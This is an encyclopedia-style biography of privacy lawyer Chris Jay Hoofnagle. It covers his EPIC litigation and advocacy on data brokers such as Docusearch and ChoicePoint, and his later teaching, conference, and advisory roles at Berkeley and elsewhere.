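# Chris Jay Hoofnagle: career from EPIC privacy advocacy to Berkeley Law professor

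## Legal education and consumer-privacy advocacy at EPIC

Chris Jay Hoofnagle is an American lawyer who works on privacy, consumer protection and cybersecurity. He is Professor of Law in Residence at the University of California, Berkeley, and a faculty director of the law school's Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. From 2000 to 2006 he worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public-interest research and advocacy group in Washington, DC. He argued before courts and regulators about what companies may do with information about people, then went on to teach the subject and write a book on the main federal agency in the field. He now also advises companies.

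Chris Jay Hoofnagle's American Law Institute member profile lists a B.A. and a law degree (J.D.), both from the University of Georgia. His entry in Justia's lawyer directory dates the J.D. to 2000. Biographies disagree about the date of the B.A. Some give 1996, while others, including Justia's, give 1999.

### US privacy law around 2000

When Hoofnagle joined EPIC, the United States had no general privacy law for businesses. Congress had passed separate acts for video rentals, cable subscriptions, bank records and driver's licenses, and the Privacy Act of 1974 covered only federal agencies. Data outside these acts had little protection. Hoofnagle (2011) later wrote in *Can Privacy Self-Regulation Work for Consumers?* that, as a result, many businesses build their systems just outside a regulated area and use the same data that the regulation covers.

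The most important of these laws for his work was the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA). It governs consumer reports, which contain information about a person's credit, character or reputation that a company supplies for decisions such as lending, insurance or hiring. The act sets accuracy standards, gives people a way to correct errors, and limits who may obtain a report and why. These requirements gave data brokers, which compile and sell files on people they don't deal with directly, a strong reason to argue that their products were not consumer reports.

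The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company broke a promise in its privacy policy, the FTC could treat that as deception. It could also study an industry and recommend legislation to Congress. For most online data, though, it relied on self-regulation, in which companies and trade associations wrote the privacy rules and the FTC enforced only what they had promised.

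EPIC, founded in 1994, had no powers of its own and worked by persuasion. Hoofnagle wrote amicus briefs (written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case), testified before legislators, published reports and complained to regulators. beSpacific's *Hearing on Use and Misuse of the Social Security Number* lists him as EPIC's deputy counsel at a House hearing in July 2003. By September 2004, when he gave the House testimony *Protecting the Privacy of Consumers' Social Security Numbers* (2004), he was associate director. In March 2005 he moved to San Francisco to run EPIC's new West Coast office, and he was also senior counsel. That year he became a non-residential fellow of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The Center's biography of him, *Non-Residential Fellow*, also lists testimony before the California Legislature and the Judicial Conference of the United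 States, the federal courts' policy body, and gives his subjects as financial services, telemarketing, consumer profiling, and gender and privacy.

### Remsburg v. Docusearch

In October 1999 Liam Youens shot and killed Amy Boyer, a former high school classmate, as she left work in New Hampshire, and then killed himself. He had found her workplace through Docusearch, an internet company that sold personal information. Dalianis (2003) described his orders in the New Hampshire Supreme Court's opinion in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc*. Youens paid $20 for Boyer's date of birth and received those of several other Amy Boyers. He paid $45 for her Social Security number, which Docusearch had taken from a "credit header", the top section of a credit report, which lists a person's name, address and Social Security number. He paid $109 for her place of work and, having heard nothing, paid again about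 three weeks later. He then got the first fee back because that search had failed. He also paid $30 for her home address.

Michele Gambino, a subcontractor, got Boyer's work address by telephoning her and lying about who she was, a practice investigators call pretexting. According to EPIC's *The Amy Boyer Case*, Gambino posed as a representative of Boyer's insurer with a refund to arrange.

Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued in federal court. The court's order, *Remsburg v. Docusearch et al* (2002), lists claims for wrongful death, two kinds of invasion of privacy, and violations of the FCRA and New Hampshire's Consumer Protection Act. Most of these claims depended on state law, so the federal judge referred five questions to the state's highest court. In July 2002, EPIC filed a brief, with Hoofnagle as first signatory, asking the court to answer yes to all five.

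| Question | EPIC's position | Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does an investigator or broker who sells information about a person owe that person a duty of care? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a person sue for intrusion if a broker takes her Social Security number from a credit header and sells it? | Yes | Yes, but she must prove the intrusion offensive |
| Can she sue for intrusion if the broker gets her work address by pretexting and sells it? | Yes | No |
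| Can she sue for commercial appropriation of her identity when a broker sells such data? | Yes | No |
| Can the target of a pretext call recover damages under the Consumer Protection Act? | Yes | Yes |

The obstacle to finding a duty of care was a rule that private citizens need not protect others from crimes by third parties. EPIC's *Amicus Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2002) argued that Docusearch's owners could foresee the danger because they had named "jealous ex-boyfriends" among the clients they tried to avoid. Their check was to ask the client for an assurance. EPIC added that without a right to sue, careless brokers would seldom be held responsible for the harm, because some states apparently did not license investigators and a website can operate from anywhere. The court also found a duty, applying an exception for conduct that creates an unreasonable risk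 of crime. It held that stalking and identity theft were foreseeable enough to require reasonable care, especially when the seller knows neither the client nor the client's purpose.

EPIC argued that information need not be secret to be private, and that the caller's need to lie showed Boyer would not have given her work address to a stranger. The court disagreed. It held that a work address is not private if any passer-by can observe it, however the caller obtained it. EPIC partly succeeded on appropriation. The court recognized the claim in New Hampshire for the first time, but only against people who exploit the reputation or prestige attached to someone's name. This excluded data brokers, because they sell the data for its own value.

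It is hard to tell how much the brief mattered. It appears in the opinion only in the list of counsel. EPIC and the court both concentrated on stalking and identity theft and quoted the same federal decision on what a thief can do with a Social Security number, but Remsburg's lawyers and a trial lawyers' association had also filed briefs. On the Consumer Protection Act, EPIC had urged the judges to follow the FTC's view of pretexting for financial data, while conceding that the agency had not explicitly extended that view to other data. The court instead relied on the state statute, which bans causing confusion about a business's "affiliation" and lets "any person injured" sue.

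The court refused to allow a common-law privacy claim for obtaining the work address by deception, but it allowed a statutory claim. Later summaries tend to overstate the ruling. According to a biography in Privacy Piracy's *Mari Frank Interviews Chris Hoofnagle, Expert on Privacy Law* (2009), the court allowed common-law privacy claims against investigators who get information by deception. The federal suit ended with Docusearch paying $85,000, the Associated Press reported.

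### Kehoe v. Fidelity Federal

Boyer had been killed, but James Kehoe, a Florida driver, had only received junk mail. The question in his case was whether someone can collect money for a breach of privacy law without showing a loss.

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts the release of motor vehicle records. From June 2000 it barred states from releasing them for marketing without the driver's express consent, but Florida did not change its law until 2004. Between 2000 and 2003 Fidelity Federal, a local savings bank, bought about 565,600 names and addresses from the state for $5,656 and sent the drivers offers to refinance their car loans. Kehoe sued on behalf of everyone on the lists. The act lets a court award actual damages, "but not less than liquidated damages," a sum fixed in advance at $2,500. The trial judge interpreted this as a minimum only for people who had first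 proved some actual damage, and Kehoe had claimed none.

That judge relied on *Doe v. Chao*, a 2004 decision in which the US Supreme Court had required proof of actual damage under the Privacy Act. In a brief that Hoofnagle signed in August 2004, EPIC and the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida explained how the two laws differed. The Privacy Act provides its $1,000 minimum to "a person entitled to recovery", a phrase that does not appear in the driver statute. The Privacy Act also binds the federal government, which is accountable to voters and Congress and subject to open-records laws, while data brokers face no comparable checks. The brief also cited the case of Rebecca Schaeffer, an actress whose killer had obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department. Under the trial judge's reading, she would have had no claim over the sale of her address until the man attacked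 her.

The federal appeals court for Florida reversed the ruling in August 2005. Wilson (2005), in *Kehoe v. Fidelity Federal Bank & Trust*, based the decision on the wording of the act. The judge reasoned that liquidated damages replace losses that are hard to measure, and that privacy losses are a prime example, so it would make little sense to require proof of loss first. Wilson also relied on the missing phrase about entitlement. Kehoe had already made that point before the trial judge, as EPIC's own brief records, so the overlap between the brief and the decision is no evidence of EPIC's influence. The court did not use the legislative history, to which EPIC gave many pages, to interpret the damages clause.

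A serious objection to damages without proof of harm is how large the total can become. At $2,500 a name, a purchase of $5,656 exposed the bank to a judgment of about $1.4 billion. Scalia (2006), in *Fidelity Federal Bank & Trust v. James Kehoe*, gave that figure when the Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's appeal, and said the total with other Florida suits could reach $40 billion. Joined by Justice Alito, he called the damages question important but thought review premature, since no court had yet decided whether the bank was liable if it did not know that Florida had failed to obtain consent. Wilson had left judges room to award less, because the act says that a court "may" award damages. The bank settled for $50 million, according to Privacy Piracy, or roughly $88 for each name it had bought.

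The ruling covered one statute, not invasions of privacy in general, and within that statute it has held up fairly well. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas later found that every appeals court to decide the precise question had agreed with *Kehoe*, although another appeals court had read identical words in a different law the opposite way.

### The 2005 report on self-regulation

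Both lawsuits came after the data had been transferred. In March 2005, Hoofnagle addressed the policy that he believed let the trade continue. His paper *Privacy Self Regulation: A Decade of Disappointment* (Hoofnagle, 2005) called on the FTC to abandon its faith in industry rules for the internet. He is the only listed author, and a note credits three EPIC law clerks with assistance. EPIC adopted the paper's conclusions as its own in its newsletter.

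He began with telemarketing, where both approaches had been tried. The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, ran an opt-out list called the Telephone Preference Service, which bound only the association's members. Consumers had to write a letter or pay by credit card to enroll online, and after 17 years the list had 4.8 million enrollments. The FTC's Do-Not-Call Registry was free, accepted enrollments by phone or internet, and covered far more telemarketers. It received 10 million numbers on its first day and held more than 80 million by the time of the report. The association's figure is for consumers and the FTC's is for telephone numbers, but that difference cannot explain such a large gap.

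Hoofnagle then reviewed the FTC's record on online privacy. In 1998 the agency surveyed 1,400 websites and found that 92% of the commercial ones collected personal information, while 14% had a privacy notice and 2% had a comprehensive policy. The FTC continued to rely on industry self-regulation. In 2000 a 3–2 majority of commissioners asked Congress for legislation, but a year later a new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the idea in favor of enforcing existing law. Industry programs had shrunk or disappeared. The Network Advertising Initiative, a code for companies that track people across websites, was down to two members. Its opt-out depended on a cookie, a small file in the browser, so anyone who deleted cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out. The data brokers' code let people opt out of sales to the "general public", but the brokers thought none of their customers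 belonged to that group.

His remedy was a legal minimum based on the Fair Information Practices, a long-standing set of principles that includes limits on collection, access to one's own file, security and accountability. He thought that, of the five practices the FTC itself endorsed, self-regulation had delivered only notice.

The case for self-regulation was partly practical. In 1999 the FTC called it "the least intrusive and most efficient means" of securing fair practices while the technology was changing so fast, and many sites had posted privacy policies by then. The law professor Eric Goldman raised a deeper objection in his 2005 blog post *EPIC Report on Privacy Self-Regulation*. Hoofnagle had written that the public was increasingly "anesthetized" to data collection, but Goldman suggested that consumers might care less about privacy than advocates do, since consumers say they want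 it and then trade it for benefits. He also doubted that rules built on the Fair Information Practices would improve social welfare.

In one poll cited in the report, 56% of people could not identify a cookie, and in another, 57% believed that a company with a privacy policy would not share their information. People who accept terms they misunderstand reveal little about their preferences. The Do-Not-Call numbers also suggest that many people will act on a preference when doing so is easy. They are weaker evidence about the web, however, because an invisible tracking image is much harder to notice than a ringing telephone. The report showed convincingly that the industry's codes had failed by their own standards, but it left open how much protection consumers would choose if they understood what was happening.

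## The ChoicePoint complaint and EPIC's San Francisco office

ChoicePoint, a company in Alpharetta, Georgia, helped found the group that wrote the data brokers' code. It had split from the credit bureau Equifax in 1997, bought more than 40 other firms and built a database of over 19 billion records. EPIC began investigating ChoicePoint's government business in June 2001, when it asked seven federal agencies for records of their dealings with companies that sell personal information. Many had not answered months later, and EPIC sued in January 2002. According to *In re*, EPIC's page on the ChoicePoint case, invoices that EPIC eventually obtained show that the US Marshals Service ran between 14,000 and 40,000 ChoicePoint searches a month. Hoofnagle's "Big Brother's Little Helpers", a law review article published in summer 2004, describes how data brokers collect and package personal data for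 law enforcement.

### The letter of December 16, 2004

That December, Hoofnagle and Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University Law School, took the matter to the FTC in a letter, EPIC's *Request for investigation into data broker products* (2004). They asked the agency to investigate whether data brokers were complying with the FCRA, and used ChoicePoint as their main example.

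ChoicePoint accepted that the act covered much of what it sold, including background checks for employers, eviction and credit screening for landlords, and claims histories and driving records for insurers. But it appeared to sell two products outside the act. One was AutoTrackXP, which let a customer search 17 billion records with as little as a name or a Social Security number. The other, a set of identity checks for banks, seemed to use much of the same data. A sample AutoTrackXP report on ChoicePoint's website contained Social Security and driver's license numbers, past addresses, property, vehicles, bankruptcies, court judgments, and information about relatives and neighbors. Private investigators, law firms, financial companies and police agencies bought these products.

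The FCRA left room for this because its definition of a consumer report depends on what the information is for. *A Model Regime of Privacy Protection* (Solove and Hoofnagle, 2005) later explained that a broker selling similar facts for tracing a witness can therefore argue that it is not selling a consumer report. The FBI reasoned similarly in a 2001 memo that EPIC obtained, concluding that the act did not apply because ChoicePoint had not collected the information the bureau wanted for any FCRA purpose.

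Hoofnagle and Solove answered that the origin of the data matters too. They cited court decisions holding that the FCRA still covers information collected for consumer reports even if the company later sells it for another purpose. In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), for instance, a federal appeals court applied the act to marketing lists that a credit bureau had drawn from its main database. By the same reasoning, AutoTrackXP would be a consumer report if ChoicePoint had built it from its employment, tenant or insurance files. People could then see and correct their reports, and buyers would need a purpose that the act permits.

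Hoofnagle and Solove had little evidence that ChoicePoint had done this. They called the similarity between AutoTrackXP and the regulated products "striking", but two databases that draw on courthouse records will look alike even if neither supplies the other. AutoTrackXP also came from another company, DBT Online, which was marketing it in 1999, a year before ChoicePoint bought the firm. ChoicePoint could still have added regulated data afterwards. Hoofnagle and Solove admitted the sources were difficult to determine and said only the FTC could trace them.

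They therefore added that if the products did fall outside the FCRA, the FTC should recommend that Congress widen the act. Otherwise, they argued, someone refused a credit card could see and correct the data behind the refusal, while someone wrongly struck off the voting rolls could not. Their example was a faulty list of felons that Florida had used before the 2000 election. They attributed the list to ChoicePoint, but EPIC (2005) later conceded that DBT had compiled it.

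Their other policy argument was that the brokers' code restricted sales by the type of customer, whereas the FCRA generally restricts them by the buyer's purpose. They wrote that someone with an investigator's or paralegal's account could look up almost anyone without stating a legal justification. They suggested that Amy Boyer might still be alive if Docusearch had needed a permitted purpose to sell her data.

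### Fason's rebuttal and EPIC's reply

ChoicePoint's president, Douglas Curling, disputed the letter on December 29. EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, replied that Curling had said nothing about why AutoTrackXP should escape the FCRA. A more detailed rebuttal came from one of ChoicePoint's customers. Bill Fason, a private investigator who had also worked as a debt collector, sent it to Politech, a mailing list run by the journalist Declan McCullagh. Fason (2005), in *An insider says EPIC hasn't done homework on credit agencies*, made these points:

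- AutoTrackXP had no payment histories, account balances or credit scores, so a lender or employer would have little use for it in place of a credit report.
- Before each search, a screen required him to certify a specific legal purpose.
- Every search left an electronic trail, and ChoicePoint could demand months or years later that he justify it.
- ChoicePoint screened its customers carefully, and there was no documented case of a private investigator using its data for identity fraud.

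He also thought the proposal would do harm. Investigators and lawyers used AutoTrackXP to find witnesses and defendants, and the FCRA does not list this as a reason for obtaining a report. He wrote that in one of his own cases, an innocent man had spent five months in jail because nobody could find a notary in time for the trial. He added that a wider FCRA would not stop deceptive phone calls like the one in the Boyer case.

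Fason was right about the contents. Hoofnagle and Solove had overstated the overlap when they wrote that police could get "the same information" from ChoicePoint as from a credit report, but their legal argument did not depend on that claim. Joel Reidenberg of Fordham University, who had been an expert witness in the *Trans Union* case, pointed out in *Two law professors defend EPIC's letter slamming credit agencies* (2005) that the test was why a company had first collected the data, regardless of whether it came from public records. He added that anyone who used AutoTrackXP to collect debts would be using it for a purpose covered by the FCRA, which could leave both the user and ChoicePoint liable. He thought only an FTC investigation or a lawsuit could show how the company handled its data.

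Hoofnagle sent the exchange to the FTC on February 1 with a supplement, EPIC's *Request for investigation into data broker products* (2005). He called most of Fason's points immaterial to the legal question but addressed certification and audits. ChoicePoint users had told EPIC that the certification was a click-through page, which he compared to the box asking visitors to an adult website whether they are 18. He knew of no case in which a data broker had audited its users and referred one for prosecution. Government documents also indicated that police searches were "cloaked" so that the company could not see them.

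Fason's and Hoofnagle's accounts of certification are compatible. Fason described what the screen required, and Hoofnagle objected that nobody checked the answer. Neither man could say how often ChoicePoint audited anyone, so Hoofnagle asked the FTC to find out.

### The breach

Two weeks later the public learned that ChoicePoint had sold data on at least 145,000 people to criminals. The thieves had opened accounts as businesses and paid for the data, EPIC (2005) wrote in a February 18 letter to Curling, citing press reports. California police said the thieves had made unauthorized address changes for at least 750 people. ChoicePoint had found about 50 fraudulent accounts in October 2004, two months before Curling disputed EPIC's complaint.

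The breach badly damaged Fason's defense of the company's controls. A year later, the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) alleged that ChoicePoint had approved applicants who gave a commercial mail drop as their address, left their last name blank, or faxed applications for supposedly separate businesses from the same number. One customer posing as an apartment-leasing business bought far more consumer reports than it had apartments. Law enforcement had been sending ChoicePoint subpoenas about fraudulent accounts since 2001. ChoicePoint settled these allegations without admitting them, but it had undeniably sold the data to impostors.

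The FTC did not accuse any genuine private investigator of identity fraud, so Fason's narrowest claim still held. But he had also made a broader claim on the same mailing list in 2002, that ChoicePoint's online system had figured in "zero cases of identity fraud", and this was no longer true.

EPIC had been right to question the vetting and the audits, but the breach gave less support to its belief that the FCRA's purpose test would have protected people. In *After the Breach*, his March 30 testimony to a California Senate committee, Hoofnagle (2005) argued that selling data according to a customer's type of business, rather than its need for the data, had contributed to the sale to criminals. Yet the thieves also obtained nearly 10,000 credit reports, for which the law already required a permitted purpose. Criminals who invent a business can also invent a purpose, unless the seller checks.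 The breach also revealed nothing about where AutoTrackXP's data came from, and the letter's legal theory depended on that fact.

### The San Francisco office and the Model Regime

The public might not have heard of the sale without a California law that, since July 1, 2003, had required companies to tell Californians when an unauthorized person obtained certain personal data about them. ChoicePoint first notified about 35,000 people in the state, then agreed to write to about 110,000 elsewhere, although no law required it to. It had searched its records only back to the day the California law took effect. Hoofnagle asked the senators why a company that cared about privacy would stop there.

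EPIC (2005) announced that Hoofnagle's San Francisco office, which opened that March, would concentrate on state initiatives and use California's laws as models for the rest of the country. These laws covered breach notices, Social Security numbers, identity theft and direct marketing. The spread of breach-notice laws soon gave this strategy some support. Only California had such a law when ChoicePoint disclosed the sale, according to Solove, and at least 23 states had one by January 2006. The ChoicePoint scandal prompted many of them to act, so EPIC's office deserves at most part of the credit.

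At the March hearing, Hoofnagle urged California's legislators to see the matter primarily as a privacy problem. Even if ChoicePoint vetted every customer perfectly, it would still be selling files on people who had few rights over them. Elizabeth Rosen, a nurse whose data the thieves had bought, testified that ChoicePoint would not give her the full file. The part she received had errors on almost every page and listed her as the owner of a deli. ChoicePoint said it could not correct reports drawn from public records. Hoofnagle and Solove replied that accurate records could still be attached to the wrong person.

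ChoicePoint had by then promised to stop selling sensitive data such as Social Security numbers, except for government work or where a "specific consumer-driven transaction or benefit" justified it. Hoofnagle objected that the company would decide what counted as a benefit, that it could change the policy later, and that the policy did not bind its competitors.

He and Solove had released their own plan on March 10. They called it the "Model Regime", invited criticism, and published a revised version on April 5 with replies. Its 16 proposals went well beyond ChoicePoint. The most important were these:

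- **Registration.** Data brokers would register with the FTC and disclose what they collect, how it is used and what kinds of customers buy it. The FTC would publish the list and run a central opt-out modeled on the Do-Not-Call Registry.
- **Credit freeze.** Credit files would be frozen unless the person chose otherwise, so that a lender could see a file only after its subject had approved the release. This would stop many thieves from opening accounts in someone else's name.
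- **Government access.** Police and other agencies would need a special court order, based on probable cause and specific suspicion, to obtain personal records from companies. There would be exceptions for emergencies and other reasonable law enforcement needs.
- **State law.** Federal privacy law would set a minimum, and states could go further.

Some of the other proposals came directly from Hoofnagle's court work. States would have to license private investigators and impose on them a duty of care toward the people they investigate, which the New Hampshire court had done in Boyer's case. Companies that broke their privacy policies or carelessly exposed data would owe a minimum sum in damages, and Congress would overturn *Doe v. Chao*, the decision the trial judge had used against Kehoe.

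The provisions on government access appealed to people wary of regulating business. Harper (2005), in *Cato's Jim Harper replies to Solove-Hoofnagle privacy regulation proposal*, singled them out for praise on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Eric Goldman, who had also criticized the self-regulation report, objected that the plan had no cost-benefit analysis. Solove and Hoofnagle answered that many of the measures were cheap, and that identity theft cost businesses tens of billions of dollars a year, so even a moderate reduction could pay for the rest. That argument is reasonable for the credit freeze but much weaker for their proposals to restrict employers' background checks and the commercial use of public records, because much of the benefit of those would have to come from something other than reduced identity theft.

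On July 28, 2005, Hoofnagle presented part of the plan to a House subcommittee in testimony on a draft data security bill. According to EPIC (2005), he asked for an optional credit freeze, which was milder than the automatic one in the Model Regime, and for audit logs to deter employees from misusing data. The bill would have given people free access to their data broker files. It would also have overridden stronger state laws and left enforcement to the FTC, which conflicted with the purpose of the San Francisco office.

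### The settlement

On January 26, 2006, the FTC announced that ChoicePoint would pay a $10 million civil penalty, the largest in the agency's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers. The number of people affected had risen to more than 163,000, and the FTC knew of at least 800 cases of identity theft. ChoicePoint also had to verify its customers, audit their use of consumer reports, and hire an outside assessor to examine its security every two years until 2026. The FTC brought four charges:

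| Count | Law | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCRA | ChoicePoint sold consumer reports to customers who had no permitted purpose |
| 2 | FCRA | It failed to verify customers and their stated uses, and sold reports despite grounds for suspicion |
| 3 | FTC Act (unfair practices) | It did not take reasonable measures to secure personal information |
| 4 | FTC Act (deceptive practices) | It falsely told the public that it vetted and monitored its customers rigorously |

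The FTC neither adopted nor rejected the letter's theory. It never mentioned AutoTrackXP in its allegations and did not argue that data from consumer-report files stays regulated in other products. The first two counts dealt with sales of consumer reports, which the FCRA already covered. The other two extended to personal information in general, including public-records files, but relied on the FTC's ordinary powers over unfair and deceptive conduct. The FTC could use those powers to punish ChoicePoint for careless selling and false promises, but they gave nobody the right to see or correct an AutoTrackXP report. Solove wrote in a post on TeachPrivacy that the settlement "does not address the letter" and that the databases remained unregulated.

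The penalty did give some support to their fallback request. A legal commentary, *ChoicePoint Latest FTC Data Security Case Produces the Largest Civil Penalty*, explains that the FCRA charges allowed large civil penalties, and that the FTC could bring those charges because some ChoicePoint subsidiaries supplied credit reports. The maximum was $2,500 per violation, or about $25 million if each of the nearly 10,000 credit reports counted as one violation. The FTC would have been in a much weaker position if the thieves had bought only data the act didn't cover.

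Even so, ChoicePoint could easily afford to pay. Insurance Journal's *FTC/ChoicePoint Reach Privacy Deal; 2005 Results Noted* (2006) reported record revenue of $1.1 billion for 2005, up 15% from the year before, so the $15 million was less than 1.5% of a year's sales. The court order had a longer effect. In 2008 ChoicePoint switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and did not notice for four months. During that time an intruder searched the data for 30 days, in a breach that affected 13,750 people. The FTC treated this as a violation of the 2006 order and obtained another $275,000 and closer reporting.

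EPIC's account of its own role changed. On the day of the settlement, EPIC (2006) said that the FTC had "failed to act on the EPIC complaint until the press reported" the sale to identity thieves. Hoofnagle credited California with drawing attention to the data brokers. By 2012, in news items collected on its *Choicepoint* page, EPIC was writing that its complaint had "produced" the $10 million settlement, and it repeated the claim in similar words until at least 2015.

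The earlier version fits the evidence better. All four charges rested on the failures that let the thieves in, and the FTC did not answer the letter's main question. The complaint may have helped. Two weeks before the news broke, Hoofnagle had asked the agency to examine ChoicePoint's audits, and EPIC said during the investigation that the FTC was acting "in part" on its complaint. But the FTC would have had strong reasons to pursue a sale of this size to criminals even if Hoofnagle and Solove had never written.

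## Posts and teaching at Berkeley, and outside advisory work

Hoofnagle left EPIC in 2006 and joined the University of California, Berkeley. He started at the Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic, where law students do legal work on technology issues under a lawyer's supervision. An early biography from the Ponemon Institute, a privacy research group, gives his titles as senior staff attorney at the clinic and senior fellow at the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology (BCLT), the law school's research and teaching center for technology law. The *BCLT Annual Bulletin 2019-20* lists courses on intellectual property, privacy, computer crime, telecoms and Silicon Valley antitrust, along with the clinic.

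| Post | Dates | What the title means |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff attorney, Samuelson Clinic | From 2006 | A lawyer who supervises students' work |
| Senior fellow, BCLT | From about 2006 | A research appointment |
| Lecturer in Residence, School of Law | 2009–2015 | A teaching post |
| Adjunct Full Professor, School of Law | 2016–2020 | A professor outside the tenure track |
| Professor of Law in Residence | Since 2020 | A permanent post centered on teaching |
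| Professor of Practice, School of Information | Since 2016 or later | A post for someone with professional experience in the field |
| Faculty director, BCLT | Probably since 2015 | One of the professors who lead the center |

Justia's directory gives the dates of Hoofnagle's lecturer and adjunct posts. The start date of his current professorship comes from AcademicJobs' *Rate My Professor Chris Hoofnagle*, a job site's summary that cites no sources, but the date matches the end of the adjunct post in Justia. AcademicJobs also says he received "security of employment" in 2020. This is the University of California's counterpart to tenure for faculty who mainly teach, which fits his title in Justia, "Teaching Professor of Law In Residence".

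*Chris J. Hoofnagle*, his page at Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm he works with, describes him as a full-time Berkeley faculty member since 2006, although his first title was staff attorney. He was not a part-time teacher paid by the course, as adjuncts are at many American universities.

It is unclear when Hoofnagle became Professor of Practice and when he became a faculty director of BCLT. AcademicJobs lists him as Professor of Practice from 2016, but American Law Institute's *Professor Chris Jay Hoofnagle*, an older profile that mentions his 2016 book, lists him as an adjunct full professor at the School of Information. He may have joined the school in 2016 and received his present title later. The Org's *Chris Hoofnagle* dates his BCLT directorship to 2006, while AcademicJobs dates it to 2015. The later date is more likely, because the Ponemon biography from his clinic years lists him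 only as a senior fellow at BCLT. The Org may have used the year he arrived.

King's College London's *Chris Hoofnagle* also lists him as a former director of Berkeley's Center for Long Term Cybersecurity, but it gives no dates, and the other biographies omit the post. He is affiliated with Berkeley's Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. King's also lists him as an elected member of the Divisional Council of Berkeley's Academic Senate, through which professors help run the university. He and Shankar Sastry, a Berkeley dean, led a project funded by the National Science Foundation to bring educationally or economically disadvantaged students into graduate school.

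### Courses

The older American Law Institute profile lists courses in computer crime law, internet law and privacy law, and a seminar on the FTC, all close to his work at EPIC. He later added cybersecurity and a course in privacy and security forensics, the examination of devices and software for evidence of what happened to data. The more recent list from King's is torts, cybersecurity, a cybersecurity working group and computer programming for lawyers.

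Torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, is a standard first-year course in American law schools. The subject overlaps with his privacy work, since the Boyer case raised tort questions about a data broker's duty of care and about intrusion.

The programming course is more unusual. It uses Python, according to the American Law Institute's current profile, a language popular with beginners because its commands are fairly easy to read. A lawyer who knows some Python can write a short program to find every email that mentions a certain person, pull the dates and dollar amounts out of thousands of contracts, or count how often a court sides with landlords. Few law students will become software developers, but many will have to question them. Programming skills help a lawyer work out which records to ask for and judge whether an engineer has answered the question. They could not have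 shown Hoofnagle and Solove where AutoTrackXP's data came from, because the two had no access to ChoicePoint's systems.

### The Privacy Law Scholars Conference

In 2008 Hoofnagle and Solove started the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (PLSC), an annual meeting for discussing unfinished papers. Authors do not present their work. According to the conference's *New to PLSC?*, participants read the draft beforehand, and a commentator opens the session with a three-to-five-minute summary and five to seven minutes of feedback. The author may reply briefly or just listen. The commentator then runs the discussion, calling on people who have turned up their name cards. By custom, those who have not yet spoken go first.

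Participants follow the Chatham House Rule, under which they may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They also need an author's permission to cite or share a draft. Authors can therefore test an argument while they can still change it, with people from companies and agencies who might be more guarded in public. These rules also keep the discussion closed to outsiders. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Law Scholars Conference, WPF commenter* describes the conference as invitation-only.

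Berkeley and George Washington, Solove's university, alternated as hosts of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference for about the first decade. The 2018 program, in the conference's *Historical Dates and Conference Hosts*, lists 78 papers in eight sessions over two days. Hoofnagle and Solove co-chaired the conference that year, and a committee of 12 academics helped select the abstracts. Participants included staff of the FTC, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and several advocacy groups. One paper was about what 15 years of the Do-Not-Call rule meant for the future of US privacy policy, a subject Hoofnagle had raised in his 2005 report on self-regulation.

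The founders have since handed over the conference. Privacy Daily's *Law Scholars See Ballooning Interest in Privacy as Tech Grows More Invasive* (2025) names Ari Waldman as its chair, and Waldman opened the May 2026 meeting at Indiana University. Gunderson Dettmer's page still lists Hoofnagle as co-chair, which is out of date.

### Legal practice and outside roles

Hoofnagle is of counsel at Gunderson Dettmer, a law firm that works with start-ups and their investors. The title means he is attached to the firm but is neither a partner nor an ordinary employee. AcademicJobs dates the arrangement to 2015. He advises the firm's clients on privacy, cybersecurity and compliance, which includes helping companies meet the kind of duties he had asked courts and regulators to impose when he was at EPIC.

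His other outside roles are mostly advisory, and the biographies give few dates for them. The American Law Institute's current profile is the best guide to which ones he still holds, because it lists a book from 2024.

| Organization | His role | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts statements of what the law is or should be | Elected member | Current |
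| The institute's Principles of the Law, Data Privacy project | Adviser | Apparently past, since only the older profile lists it |
| Constella Intelligence, formerly 4iQ, which tracks stolen personal data online | Advisory board member | Current, according to the institute's profile |
| National Academies' Intelligence Science and Technology Experts Group, which gives US intelligence agencies access to outside scientists and other experts | Member | Unclear, since the institute's current profile omits it |
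| King's College London | Visiting Senior Research Fellow | On the college's website, without dates |
| Digital Trust Foundation, a privacy grant-maker created through a class-action settlement with Facebook | President | Past |

According to The Org, the subject of his visit to King's is national security and the use of AI and machine learning in defense. Gunderson Dettmer lists him as a member of two groups that bring businesses and law enforcement together: the San Francisco Electronic Crimes Task Force and InfraGard, an FBI partnership with private companies. It is unclear whether he still belongs to either.

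### Palantir

Hoofnagle's role at Palantir Technologies has drawn public criticism. Palantir sells software that combines an organization's scattered records so analysts can search them together and trace connections between people, places and events. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Joe Lonsdale founded the company in 2004, and the CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor. Bloomberg's *Palantir Dropped by Berkeley Privacy Conference After Complaints* lists the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Internal Revenue Service among the users of its software.

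Gunderson Dettmer lists Hoofnagle as a member of Palantir's Council on Privacy and Civil Liberties, and The Org calls him an advisory board member. Short biographies, such as the one Stanford Law School published for a conference, say that he "serves on boards" for Constella and Palantir. A reader could easily take this to mean that he is a director, but none of these sources says he is a director of Palantir.

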